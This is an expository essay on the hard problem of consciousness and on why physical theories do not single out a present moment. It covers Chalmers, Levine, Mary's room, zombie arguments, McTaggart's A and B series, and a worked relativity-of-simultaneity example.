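# The hard problem of consciousness and the absence of the present moment from physics

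## What do "experience", "the present" and "a physical description" mean?

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience. A separate puzzle in the philosophy of time is that physical theories relate times to one another but seem to contain nothing that marks one of them as now. Albert Einstein told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that this puzzle seriously worried him and that physics cannot describe the present. The wording is Carnap's, from his intellectual autobiography, published in 1963, after Einstein's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) reprints the account. *Time of Philosophers, Time of Physicists, Time of Mathematicians* (2011) dates Einstein's worries to the early 1950s, about ten years before Carnap's account appeared.

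By this account, Einstein thought that the experience of the present means something special for people, essentially different from the past and the future, and that this difference "does not and cannot occur within physics". Carnap replied that science leaves nothing out, because physics describes the order of events and psychology can describe, and in principle explain, how people experience time, including why they feel differently about the past and the future. This did not satisfy Einstein, and Carnap suspected that he had failed to separate experience from knowledge. In Carnap's view, the experience of the present may disturb people, but it leaves no theoretical question open. Both men thought that science was not to blame, and in this they differed from the French philosopher Henri Bergson.

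The physicist David Mermin stresses in *QBism as CBism* (2013) that Einstein's puzzle about the present arises for a single person in a single place, and that it arises just as much in Newton's physics. The puzzle therefore doesn't depend on relativity, in which observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

### A thrown ball

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second. If one ignores the air and rounds the acceleration due to gravity to 10 metres per second per second, the ball's height in metres, t seconds after it leaves the hand, is

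h(t) = 20t − 5t²

The ball is 15 metres up at t = 1, peaks at 20 metres at t = 2, passes 15 metres again at t = 3 and is back at the hand at t = 4.

This example has the usual ingredients of a physical description, which are states, a law and relations among the states. A state consists of the values of the relevant quantities at a time. For the ball, these are its height and its velocity, and the velocity is 20 − 10t. The law connects the states at different times. Here, the law is that the upward velocity falls by 10 metres per second every second. From the law and any one state, a student can calculate all earlier and later states. One relation among the states is the two seconds between the ball's two passes through 15 metres.

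The formula distinguishes t = 1 from t = 3. The ball is at the same height at both times, but it is rising at 10 metres per second at t = 1 and falling at 10 metres per second at t = 3. The formula does not, however, indicate which value t has now. It is the same whether the ball is currently rising, is currently falling or landed last week.

Physicists call t a parameter. It ranges over all its values, and no equation singles one of them out. In *What is Time?* (2022), the theoretical physicist Gernot Münster gives an even simpler case, a particle on which no force acts, whose position is x(t) = vt for a constant velocity v. Physicists sometimes refer to particular dates, but in a tenseless way. Münster mentions the detection of gravitational waves on 14 September 2015 and the supernova that Tycho Brahe recorded on 11 November 1572. A date gives an event its place in the calendar, but someone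 who knows only the date cannot tell whether the event is over.

The formula also contains nothing about what seeing the ball is like. It was never meant to, and a fuller description would include the light bouncing off the ball, the watcher's retina and the activity in the watcher's brain. But these additions would also consist of states, laws and relations. The hard problem is about whether enough of them would ever account for the experience.

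All such descriptions contain what is often called *structure and dynamics*, meaning how things are related and arranged, and how that arrangement changes over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* describes these as how a thing is put together and how it changes, and adds function, or what a thing does. Function can be included in structure and dynamics, because what a thing does is a matter of how its states depend on other states over time. The formula for the ball, for example, captures only a pattern of heights and times, so it would fit a stone or an orange equally well.

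Florian Fischer recounts in *Carnap's Logic of Science and Reference to the Present Moment* (2016) that Carnap thought we can turn every scientific statement into a statement about structure, and that we should, because anything people can convey only by pointing at it is ultimately subjective. This view makes his calm reply to Einstein easier to understand.

### Experience

In this debate, *experience* means what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state. Many philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. The phrase "what it is like" became common through Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which holds that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". The word "like" is a little misleading, since the phrase refers to how things are for the creature itself and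 not to a resemblance. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a ball. Nagel chose bats because they find their way by echolocation, a sense that people do not have, yet few people doubt that there is something it is like to be a bat.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel divides this into two components, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts his division. When someone watches the ball, one component is the particular character of what appears, such as the ball's whiteness against the sky. The other is the fact that it appears *to* someone.

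In everyday speech "conscious" covers several other things, and most confusions in this area come from sliding between them:

- **Attention** is the selection of some information for further processing. A camera that tracks the ball performs a selection of this kind, whether or not there is anything it is like to be a camera. And a person who is intent on the ball may still faintly feel the grass underfoot.
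- **Report** is saying or signalling what one perceives. A radar gun displays the ball's speed. A completely paralysed person may see the ball and have no means of telling anyone.
- **Wakefulness** is a level of arousal. Dreamers have experiences while they are asleep, and patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through cycles of sleeping and waking with no outward sign of experience.

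These are distinctions between concepts, so experience could still turn out to be nothing more than some function of this sort, as some philosophers and neuroscientists think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such theory, the global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious if and only if it is available for many of the mind's other systems to use. That is a substantive claim about experience, but it would be trivial if "experience" simply meant "availability".

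### Fixing the facts

Much of the dispute about experience is over whether the physical facts fix it or, in technical terms, whether experience *supervenes* on them. Facts of kind M supervene on facts of kind P when any two possible situations that match in all their P facts also match in all their M facts. The ball's highest point supervenes on its heights over time, because two throws with the same height at every instant must have the same highest point. The reverse need not hold. A ball dropped from rest at 20 metres has the same highest point as the thrown ball, but its height changes differently over time.

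*Physicalism* is the view that the physical facts fix all the facts. If it is true, a duplicate of the universe that is exact to the last particle, and to which nothing has been added, would also duplicate every share price and every toothache. (The clause about nothing being added is there because a physicalist has no need to deny that there could have been a universe with all of our physics and a ghost besides.)

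*Dualism* here means the view that some mental properties are fundamental, and that the physical facts do not fix them. This version requires only properties, not the immaterial soul associated with Descartes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as adding consciousness to the list of what exists as an unreduced feature of reality, on a par with gravity and electromagnetism. A dualist can grant that a certain brain state always produces a certain experience, but thinks an extra law of nature is needed to connect them. A physicalist thinks no extra law is needed, just as none is needed to get from the ball's heights to its peak.

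Fixing is a relation between facts, and is separate from how people come to know them. People know something *a priori* when they can know it without observation, beyond whatever it took to learn the words. For example, we can work out a priori from the formula that the ball is at 15 metres when t is 1 or 3, because setting 20t − 5t² equal to 15 and rearranging gives t² − 4t + 3 = 0, which factors into (t − 1)(t − 3) = 0. But someone has to measure the speed at which the ball left the hand, 20 metres per second. Some facts can fix others even when the connection between them can't be known a priori. Facts about H₂O molecules fix the facts about water, yet chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H₂O. So it is at least consistent to hold that the physical facts fix every experience while doubting that anyone could work out the experience from the physics by reasoning alone.

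### "Now", and two ways of ordering events

"Now", like "I" and "here", is an *indexical*, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The sentence "the ball is at its highest point now" is true if someone says it at t = 2 and false if they say it at t = 3. Carnap thought that scientists could and should replace indexicals with names, places and dates, as Fischer documents, so that the sentence would become "the ball is at its highest point at t = 2". The "is" in this new sentence is *tenseless*, meaning that the verb doesn't refer to any time, like the "is" in "seven is prime" and unlike the "is" in "it is raining", which refers to the present. If the new sentence is true, it is true whenever anyone says it.

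The standard terms for what this replacement keeps and drops come from *The Unreality of Time* (1908), by the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. He distinguished two ways in which people order events. The *A series* runs from the far past through the near past to the present, and then through the near future to the far future. The *B series* runs from earlier to later. An event's position in the A series keeps changing, but its position in the B series is permanent, so if one event is ever earlier than another, it always is. McTaggart's example was the death of Queen Anne. It is always a death, always hers, and always has the same causes and effects, but it was once in the future, then it was present, and since then it has been getting further into the past. McTaggart argued that time requires an A series, that an A series involves a contradiction, and that time is therefore unreal.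 Few philosophers have accepted that conclusion, but nearly all have kept the distinction.

The present is also distinct from the direction of time. Replacing t with 4 − t in the ball's formula, which amounts to running a film of the throw backwards, gives 20t − 5t² again, so the reversed film shows an equally lawful throw. Münster notes that the fundamental laws are reversible in much the same way, apart from a small exception among the weak interactions of particles, and that physicists trace the difference between past and future to the highly ordered state in which the universe began. McTaggart called an order without a direction the *C series* and compared it to the letters of the alphabet. But even a series with a direction need not contain a present, just as the arrows on a one-way street show which way traffic runs but not where a particular car is.

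An *A-theory* is any view on which one moment is objectively present and different moments are present in turn. A-theorists disagree about what else exists. *Presentists* hold that only the present exists. On the *growing block* theory, the past exists too, and reality grows as new events are added at its leading edge. On the *moving spotlight* theory, past, present and future all exist, and presentness moves along them. In 1923, C. D. Broad compared this movement to the light of a policeman's lantern passing over the fronts of the houses in a street.

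According to the *B-theory*, all times are equally real and differ only as earlier, later or simultaneous. B-theorists accept that things change, but they give a different account of what change is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* gives the example of an autumn leaf, whose change of colour consists in its being green at an earlier time and red at a later one. B-theorists also accept that people will go on saying "now". Older B-theorists, Carnap among them, believed that a sentence containing "now" could be translated into a tenseless one without losing meaning. Most have since given that up, and claim only that tenseless facts are enough to make such sentences true when people say them.

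The B-theory is pictured as a *block universe*, a four-dimensional whole (three dimensions of space and one of time) that contains all events and has no moment marked as present. A graph of the ball's height against t is a thin slice of it. The graph shows the whole throw, from the hand and back to the hand, and nothing moves along the curve. A moving-spotlight theorist could accept the same graph and add a glowing dot that slides along it, so the definition has to include the absence of a marked present as well as the four dimensions.

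## Why would a complete physical account leave experience unexplained?

Suppose neuroscientists described everything that happens, down to the last molecule, in someone who watches the thrown ball. According to the philosopher David Chalmers, they would still not have explained why the watcher has any experience of the ball.

Chalmers named the hard problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), his reply to 26 commentaries, he wrote that everyone had known all along what the hard problem was, and that he had added little beyond a catchy label.

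### Functions, mechanisms and a leftover question

Chalmers begins with what he calls the easy problems of consciousness, which include explaining how people tell stimuli apart and react to them, how the brain integrates information, how people report their mental states, and how waking differs from sleep. He calls these problems easy because they all concern how something performs a *function*, by which he means any causal role in producing behaviour, though he guesses that working out the details will take a century or two. To explain how the watcher can report seeing the ball, a neuroscientist has to find the mechanism that retrieves information about the watcher's visual state and makes it available for speech. After that, little about reportability is left to explain, because "reportability" just means the capacity to make such reports.

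Chalmers compares explaining experience with explaining the gene. Biologists wanted to know what stores hereditary information and transmits it to the next generation, and they found that DNA does. Someone who accepts this but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a *gene* has misunderstood the word. Chalmers argues that someone who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask, without any such misunderstanding, why a person experiences any of it. Experience isn't defined by a function, so explaining how the brain performs its functions leaves that question open.

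He then extends the point from neuroscience to physics as a whole. A physical account can explain a large structure by its small parts, and a function by the mechanism behind it, because facts about the parts and the mechanism entail the facts about the structure and the function. But structure and dynamics entail only more structure and dynamics. In *David Chalmers on Mind and Consciousness*, Brown summarizes the argument in two premises: physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and explaining these isn't enough to explain consciousness. It follows that no physical account can explain consciousness.

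If this is right, exotic physics won't help. Chalmers considers chaos theory, Roger Penrose's idea that the brain does something no algorithm can do, and quantum mechanics. He finds it just as unclear why any of these processes should give rise to experience as why ordinary neurons should. He suspects that the quantum proposals appeal to people because of a "Law of Minimization of Mystery": consciousness and quantum mechanics are both mysterious, so perhaps the two mysteries have a common source.

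Vitalists were wrong to claim that no physical account could explain living things, which suggests an obvious objection to the same claim about experience. Chalmers answers that the vitalists had a different doubt. They doubted that physical mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction and adaptation, and the doubt faded once biologists found mechanisms that do. They didn't ask why a thing that reproduces, adapts and metabolises should also be alive. The vital spirit they proposed was a hypothesis meant to explain those functions, so biologists could drop it when a better explanation came along, whereas experience is one of the things that people want explained.

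Other critics draw an analogy with heat and light. Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher who thinks that electromagnetic theory leaves out "luminescence", because we can conceive of a universe with all the same electromagnetic waves in which everything is dark. Chalmers points out that we can make sense of such a universe only by supposing that the waves travel as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing. The example is therefore plausible only because it involves conscious experience, which is the very thing in dispute.

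This reply blocks the simple induction that science has explained everything else and so will explain experience too, but it doesn't establish that there is more to experience than functions. Daniel Dennett reports that when he examines his own mind, he finds only reactions and abilities that need explaining. Chalmers thinks this list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field itself. But he concedes that Dennett could, with some justice, accuse him of giving no argument here either, since all his arguments assume a notion of consciousness that he has distinguished from functional ones. He puts the burden of proof on Dennett because most people find it obvious that something more needs explaining, which is a fair reason to assign the burden but doesn't prove the claim. Anyone who rejects this starting point can resist everything built on it. Illusionists do so because they hold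 that experience as philosophers describe it only seems to exist.

### What laboratory tests can settle

Chalmers applied his argument to the neuroscience of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that consciousness depends on oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex, which might bind separate pieces of information about one object, such as its colour and shape. Chalmers replied that this might well explain binding, but that nobody had explained why binding should come with experience. He made the same objection to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Koch had already more or less agreed in a 1992 interview, which Chalmers quotes. He suggested forgetting about subjective feelings for the moment, as they may not have a scientific solution, and studying visual awareness instead.

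The experiments have since become much more demanding. The best known appeared in *Nature*, with Koch and Chalmers among its many authors. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two theories against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and that network is probably at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected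 and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for occasional targets. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is good at locating activity, and in 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is good at timing it. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. Everyone could see every picture clearly, so the experiment was about where and when the brain carries the content of an experience, not what separates seen pictures from unseen ones.

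Both theories had some success with where in the brain the contents of experience are found. A computer program using signals from electrodes at the back of the cortex could tell whether a patient was looking at a face or an object with more than 95% accuracy. With signals from the prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. But the program could tell which way a face was turned only from the back of the cortex, apart from a faint prefrontal signal in the MEG data that may have leaked from further back. This is awkward for workspace theory, because people who see a face also see which way it is turned.

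The theories' predictions about timing fared worse. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern. Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back of the cortex that lasts as long as the picture does, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. But the theory also predicts that areas at the back of the cortex stay in synchrony throughout, and the researchers found only brief synchrony. This is a serious failure for the theory, which holds that a network's connections determine what the experience is. The planned measure of links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects gave workspace theory no support, though a second measure found such links in the time window the theory predicts.

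Ferrante and colleagues explain that they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, not the theory's mathematical or computational core, so a supporter of either theory could keep the core and change the location. Supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. The missing burst is hard to dismiss as a fault of the instruments, though. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) points out that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared, and that other parts of the brain responded clearly when the pictures disappeared. More evidence may follow, because the collaboration devised two experiments, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), which released some of the recordings to other researchers.

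If one theory had passed every test, though, neuroscientists would know which brain activity goes with seeing a face, where it occurs and how long it lasts, and they could discard several rival accounts. They might also explain some of the structure of experience. Chalmers allows that an account of how the visual system discriminates colours could explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue. But physicalists and dualists can both accept a perfect correlation between a kind of brain activity and an experience. Such a correlation would leave the question of why that activity comes with any experience as open as it was in 1995.

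### Heat, pain and the explanatory gap

The term "explanatory gap" is older than "hard problem". Levine introduced it in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). (Materialism is an older name for physicalism, and *qualia* are the felt qualities of experiences.) He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and they stand in here for whatever the correct neuroscience of pain turns out to be.

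Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew it by what it does. It makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, makes some gases rise and causes sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry make it intelligible how moving molecules could do these things. Since the notion of heat contained nothing beyond this causal role, the discovery left nothing about heat unexplained. (The way warmth *feels* is a leftover, but it is a fact about experience, and Levine returns it to that problem.)

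C-fibre firing explains the causal role of pain. When a sharp object breaks the skin, nerve endings respond, the C-fibres fire and the hand pulls back. But the notion of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing fits that feeling better than some other feeling, or none. Levine makes the same point with colour. R is the whole physical account of what happens when someone sees a ripe apple, and G is the account for a cucumber. It seems just as easy to imagine G going with the experience of red as to imagine R going with it, so R does not explain why the apple looks the way it does.

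One might answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. Physicists don't derive the value of the gravitational constant from anything deeper, and few people are troubled by this. Levine replies that we expect brute facts at the bottom level of physics, but consciousness, as far as anyone knows, occurs only in large and highly organised systems. A physicalist thinks that everything at that level is intelligible in terms of the levels below, so a brute link between C-fibres and pain would be a basic fact where the physicalist expects none. Levine admits that his reply is incomplete because he has no general theory of what makes something intelligible.

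Levine does not conclude that physicalism is false. He was adapting an argument by Saul Kripke, who held that if pain were C-fibre firing, the two would necessarily be identical, and that our ability to imagine one without the other therefore counts against the identity. Levine thinks this ability shows only that we don't understand the connection, which leaves open the possibility that pain is the firing of C-fibres.

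His argument also has a consequence for experiments. Aliens might behave as people in pain do but have hydraulic nervous systems, with D-valves that open where human C-fibres fire. Pain might be C-fibre firing, in which case the aliens feel none, or it might be either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening, in which case they feel it. No experiment on people could decide between these hypotheses, because both predict the same results for people. If scientists understood why C-fibre firing feels as it does, they could check whether D-valves have whatever feature is responsible. Without that understanding, they don't know which similarities matter. Animals raise a milder version of the difficulty. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Such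 experiments can show whether a mouse's brain follows a pattern that accompanies experience in people, but whether the pattern also indicates experience in a mouse depends on how much similarity is enough.

### Mary's black-and-white room

Frank Jackson turned the gap into an argument against physicalism in 1982. In his story, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white monitor. She specialises in vision and learns all the physical information about it, from the wavelengths that stimulate the retina to the muscle movements that produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that not all information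 is physical and that physicalism is false.

C. D. Broad, who also used the image of the policeman's lantern, had told a similar story in 1925. His "mathematical archangel" knows the exact structure of ammonia but can't predict its smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why Mary's story displaced Broad's. If a physicalist insists that the archangel *would* know the smell, the discussion stalls. But Mary seems to learn what red looks like when she leaves the room, and anyone who says she already knew has to explain why it seems that way.

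Dennett says that Mary already knew what seeing colour would be like. Suppose someone tries to trick her with a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, recognise the activity that goes with blue, and see through the trick. Perhaps we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would be like. But the example shows only that Mary could use a scanner to work out which colour she is seeing after she has looked. It leaves open whether she could have worked out beforehand what the experience would be like.

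On another view, Mary gains abilities but no information. She can now recognise, imagine and remember red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin challenges this view with a variation on the case. Marianna, also raised in black and white, moves first to a room with randomly coloured objects, but no bananas and no pictures of the sky. Shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she wonders which of them matches the way the sky looks to most people, and she may guess red. She can already recognise and imagine the colours, but she does not know the answer to her question, and her guess can be false. This suggests that there is information to gain as well as skill.

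Most physicalists who discuss Mary choose a third reply, granting that she gains knowledge but denying that she learns a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the case of John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks "I am in Venice". If he has forgotten that he is John, he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he later thinks "I am in Amsterdam", he knows something in a new way, but many philosophers would say that he knew the fact all along. Perhaps Mary, too, thinks of a physical fact she already knew using a new concept, one that people can get only by having the experience.

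Jackson's argument assumes that if physicalism is true, Mary could deduce everything about colour vision from the physics. Water seems to be a counterexample, since nobody can deduce a priori that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H₂O does. Jackson replied in 1995 that this fact is only part of the physical account. Once someone adds that H₂O is the clear, almost tasteless stuff in the lakes and oceans that people call "water", the conclusion follows by reasoning alone. Mary has the complete physical account, so if physicalism were true she should be able to make the deduction. In the late 1990s Jackson rejected the whole argument and became a physicalist. Philosophers who reject it still disagree about where it goes wrong.

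### Zombies and the formal argument

A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. Zombies behave just as people do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some even spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but the zombie argument requires only that they could have existed.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers uses P for the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that somebody is conscious. In its simplest form, his argument is that P and not-Q is conceivable, that if it is conceivable it is possible, and that if it is possible physicalism is false. Few people dispute the last step. If there could have been a world with all our physics and no experience, then, in Kripke's metaphor, God had more work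 to do after fixing the physical facts.

The argument works without zombies, as long as we can conceive of a physical duplicate of the watcher who briefly sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background behind the ball. Objections that rely on the strangeness of zombies therefore don't address the main argument.

Chalmers calls a hypothesis conceivable if nobody could rule it out a priori, even with ideal powers of reasoning. The negation of a complicated theorem is inconceivable in this sense, even if most people can't see why, because a good enough reasoner would find the contradiction. Some philosophers suspect that zombies are inconceivable too, and that a cleverer person, or one who knew more neuroscience, would see that they make no sense. Chalmers replies that the reasoner would need some link in meaning between physical concepts, which are all about structure and dynamics,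 and concepts of experience. The only such link he finds at all tenable is that words for experience are words for functions, so that a being that functions as we do is conscious by definition. The dispute about whether zombies are conceivable thus comes down to the earlier one about whether functions are all that needs explaining.

### Two ways of considering "water is H₂O"

The step from conceivable to possible faces a well-known difficulty, which is that some conceivable things are apparently impossible. Water is again an example. Nobody can rule out a priori that water is something other than H₂O, yet most philosophers agree with Kripke that it could not have been anything else, because a different substance wouldn't have been water.

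Chalmers deals with this by separating two questions about a possible world. The standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear, drinkable liquid in its lakes and oceans is another compound, XYZ. The first question is whether water would be H₂O if our own world turned out to be like Twin Earth. It wouldn't, because "water" would be our name for XYZ. The second question takes it as given that the liquid in our lakes is H₂O and treats Twin Earth as a way things might have been. Twin Earth then contains no water, only something that resembles it, and "water is H₂O" remains true. Philosophers call the pattern of answers to the first kind of question a sentence's *primary intension*, and the pattern for the second kind its *secondary intension*.

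| Is "water is H₂O" true? | If our world is like this (primary) | If our world might have been like this (secondary) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with H₂O in the lakes | Yes | Yes |
| Twin Earth, with XYZ in the lakes | No | Yes |

This removes the sting from the counterexample. A person who conceives that water is not H₂O has hold of a real possibility, namely Twin Earth. The mistake is only in describing Twin Earth as a world where water isn't H₂O. Chalmers argues that the other standard examples work in the same way, and that conceivability is therefore a good guide to primary possibility, meaning that some possible world would make the sentence true if it turned out to be ours. (Strictly speaking, each of these worlds needs a marked individual and a marked time, to represent who and when one would be in it. The truths in P don't supply either.)

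Physicalism, however, is a claim about secondary possibility: given what our physical properties actually are, they could not have existed without experience. So the argument has to get from primary to secondary possibility, which it can do if the two intensions coincide for both Q and P. This is plausible for Q, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas XYZ can resemble water without being water.

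For P it is less clear. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration and attracting other masses. Perhaps in some other world a different property, "schmass", does those things. That world would match ours in all its structure and dynamics but differ in what has the structure. We might then be conceiving of a schmass world without experience, while the mass in our own world brings experience with it. The view that something of this sort is true is Russellian monism, and Chalmers writes it into the conclusion:

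1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If P and not-Q is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P and not-Q is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore, either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that structure and dynamics alone do not determine experience, which is a more modest conclusion than the popular version suggests. Chalmers accepts that Russellian monism might count as a form of physicalism, though he expects that many physicalists would reject it.

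### Does conceiving show what is possible?

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They can't use the example of water to support this, because what people conceived in that case did correspond to a possible world, whereas physicalists have to say that no possible world corresponds to zombies. Chalmers calls this kind of necessity "strong" and considers it strange, with no other clear examples. According to Brown, Ned Block answers that identities never have explanations. Scientists accept that water is H₂O because it lets them explain why water freezes when it does, and they could accept that pain is a certain brain state for the same kind of reason. Brown traces the disagreement to an old one over whether every positive fact must have an explanation. People who think so will find an unexplained identity between pain and a brain state intolerable,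 while Block accepts one.

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, attacks the step from conceivability to possibility by showing that physicalists can use it too. An *anti-zombie* is a physical duplicate of a person, in a physical duplicate of our universe, that has no non-physical properties but still has all the person's experiences. Its experiences are therefore physical. This description seems as coherent as that of a zombie. If conceivability shows possibility, anti-zombies are possible, so in some possible world the microphysical facts are enough for experience. Our world has the same microphysical facts, so they would be enough here too, and experience would be physical.

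The two arguments can't both be sound. Either one of the creatures isn't really conceivable, or conceiving isn't a reliable guide to what is possible. Frankish compares this to Stephen Yablo's puzzle about a god who exists necessarily. We seem able to conceive that such a being exists, and also that it doesn't. But if a necessary being exists in any possible world, it exists in all of them, so only one of these can be possible.

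Chalmers had already considered a related argument, which starts from the premise that P can be conceived to *necessarily* bring Q with it. He objects that this means conceiving something about all possible worlds, and that conceivability may be a guide to possibility only for what a single world contains. Frankish believes that the anti-zombie argument avoids this objection, because we need only imagine one world in which certain brain events are experiences. He adds that Russellian monists cannot escape his argument. If it works, the structure of the physical world is enough for experience, whatever has that structure.

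A dualist who thinks that experience acts on the body might object that a purely physical duplicate of our world would unfold differently from ours, since it would lack some of the causes. Frankish grants that this is a worry, and a bigger one for his argument than for the zombie argument. Both arguments depend on the duplicate unfolding as our world does, but Frankish is arguing against dualism, so he has more reason to avoid begging the question against one kind of dualist. A defender of zombies can also avoid the difficulty by starting from a world superficially like ours in which physical causes fill any gaps.

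Frankish calls the result a stand-off, and concludes that the zombie argument gives no independent reason to reject physicalism. Whether it is a stand-off depends on how much conceiving requires. If it only requires that nobody has ruled the creature out by reasoning, zombies and anti-zombies are equally conceivable. But Chalmers also describes a more demanding kind of conceiving, in which a person coherently imagines a situation and can tell that the hypothesis is true in it. Imagining that experience is absent is fairly easy. Imagining that a set of neural events simply *is* the look of a white ball, with nothing added, is harder because, as Levine argued, nothing in the events makes this intelligible. Zombies are therefore slightly easier to conceive of than anti-zombies, but this difference depends on the explanatory gap, so a physicalist who thinks that the gap is in our understanding,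 and not in the world, has no reason to give up physicalism.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed (23% of the target group), about 62% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30% denied it. On the mind in general, 52% favoured physicalism and 32% rejected it. Many physicalists must therefore accept that there is a hard problem, even allowing for the smaller number of people who answered the hard problem question. On zombies, 16% thought them inconceivable, 37% thought them conceivable but impossible, and 24% thought them possible. The remaining 23% or so gave some other answer.

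## Does any physical theory say which moment is the present?

No established physical theory specifies which moment is the present. As Mermin stressed, this was already true of Newton's physics. Einstein introduced a different claim, that no single present extends across space. People often give relativity as the reason physics doesn't mark a present moment, which confuses the two claims.

### Newton's layers

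In Newton's physics, a definite amount of time separates any two events, however far apart they are, and everyone who measures it correctly gets the same answer. If the amount is zero, the events are simultaneous. One can therefore divide history into layers, each containing everything that happens in the universe at one time, and arrange them from earlier to later.

Nothing in the theory marks one of these layers as the current one, just as the formula for the thrown ball didn't give the current value of t. Newton wrote that absolute time "flows uniformly", but his laws of motion don't use this flow. Münster thinks this is to be expected, because physicists look for regularities that hold at all times, so their laws can't refer to one particular moment. A complete history of the universe would contain no present either, although Mermin remarks that his own experience leads him to expect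 a glowing point at the end of the curve that represents his life in spacetime.

An A-theorist could add a present to Newton's physics without contradicting it. A presentist would say that only one layer of simultaneous events is real, and a growing-block theorist would say that one layer is the latest. Each layer spans the universe, so the present would be the same for everyone. Relativity is a problem for A-theorists because it has no such layers.

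### Why simultaneity depends on motion

Einstein based the special theory of relativity (1905) on two postulates. The first is that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity. The second is that light in empty space has the same speed c, about 300 million metres per second, for all of them. Somebody who runs after a flash of light still measures it moving away at c.

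An observer needs a rule to work out which distant events are happening now. *The fate of presentism in modern physics* (Wüthrich, 2012) describes the usual one, named after Einstein and Henri Poincaré. The observer sends out a flash of light, waits for the reflection, and assumes that the flash reached the distant object halfway between the time it was sent and the time its reflection returned.

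Suppose Ted is standing at a lamp post and Alice walks past him at a constant speed v. Ted sets t = 0 and x = 0 at the time and place she passes, so her position is x = vt. She sent a flash of light ahead of her at t = −s, and its reflection from a distant object reaches her at t = s. Her watch may run slow as Ted measures it, but it does so at a constant rate, so by her watch too she passes the lamp post exactly halfway between sending the flash and receiving the reflection. She concludes that the flash reached the distant object just as she passed the lamp post.

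Ted can calculate when it got there by his own clocks. The outgoing flash starts at x = −vs and the reflection ends at x = vs, so at time t their positions are

outgoing: x = −vs + c(t + s)

returning: x = vs + c(s − t)

They meet at the distant object. Setting the two expressions equal gives t = vs/c, and putting this back into either of them gives x = cs. Replacing s with x/c then gives

t = vx/c²

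By Ted's clocks, the distant event that Alice counts as simultaneous with her passing the lamp post happens vx/c² after she passes it. For someone walking the other way, v is negative, so the event they count as simultaneous happens before they pass it. Alice and Ted have both applied the same rule correctly, and the same laws hold for both of them, so physics gives no reason to prefer either answer.

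Over distances on Earth, the shift is far too small to notice. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, it is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second for an event ten kilometres away, but it grows in proportion to the distance.

### Two walkers and a galaxy

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Suppose, for simplicity, that it is at rest relative to Earth and that Alice is walking towards it at 1 metre per second, which is one 300-millionth of the speed of light. Light takes 2.5 million years to cover the distance, and one 300-millionth of that is about three days.

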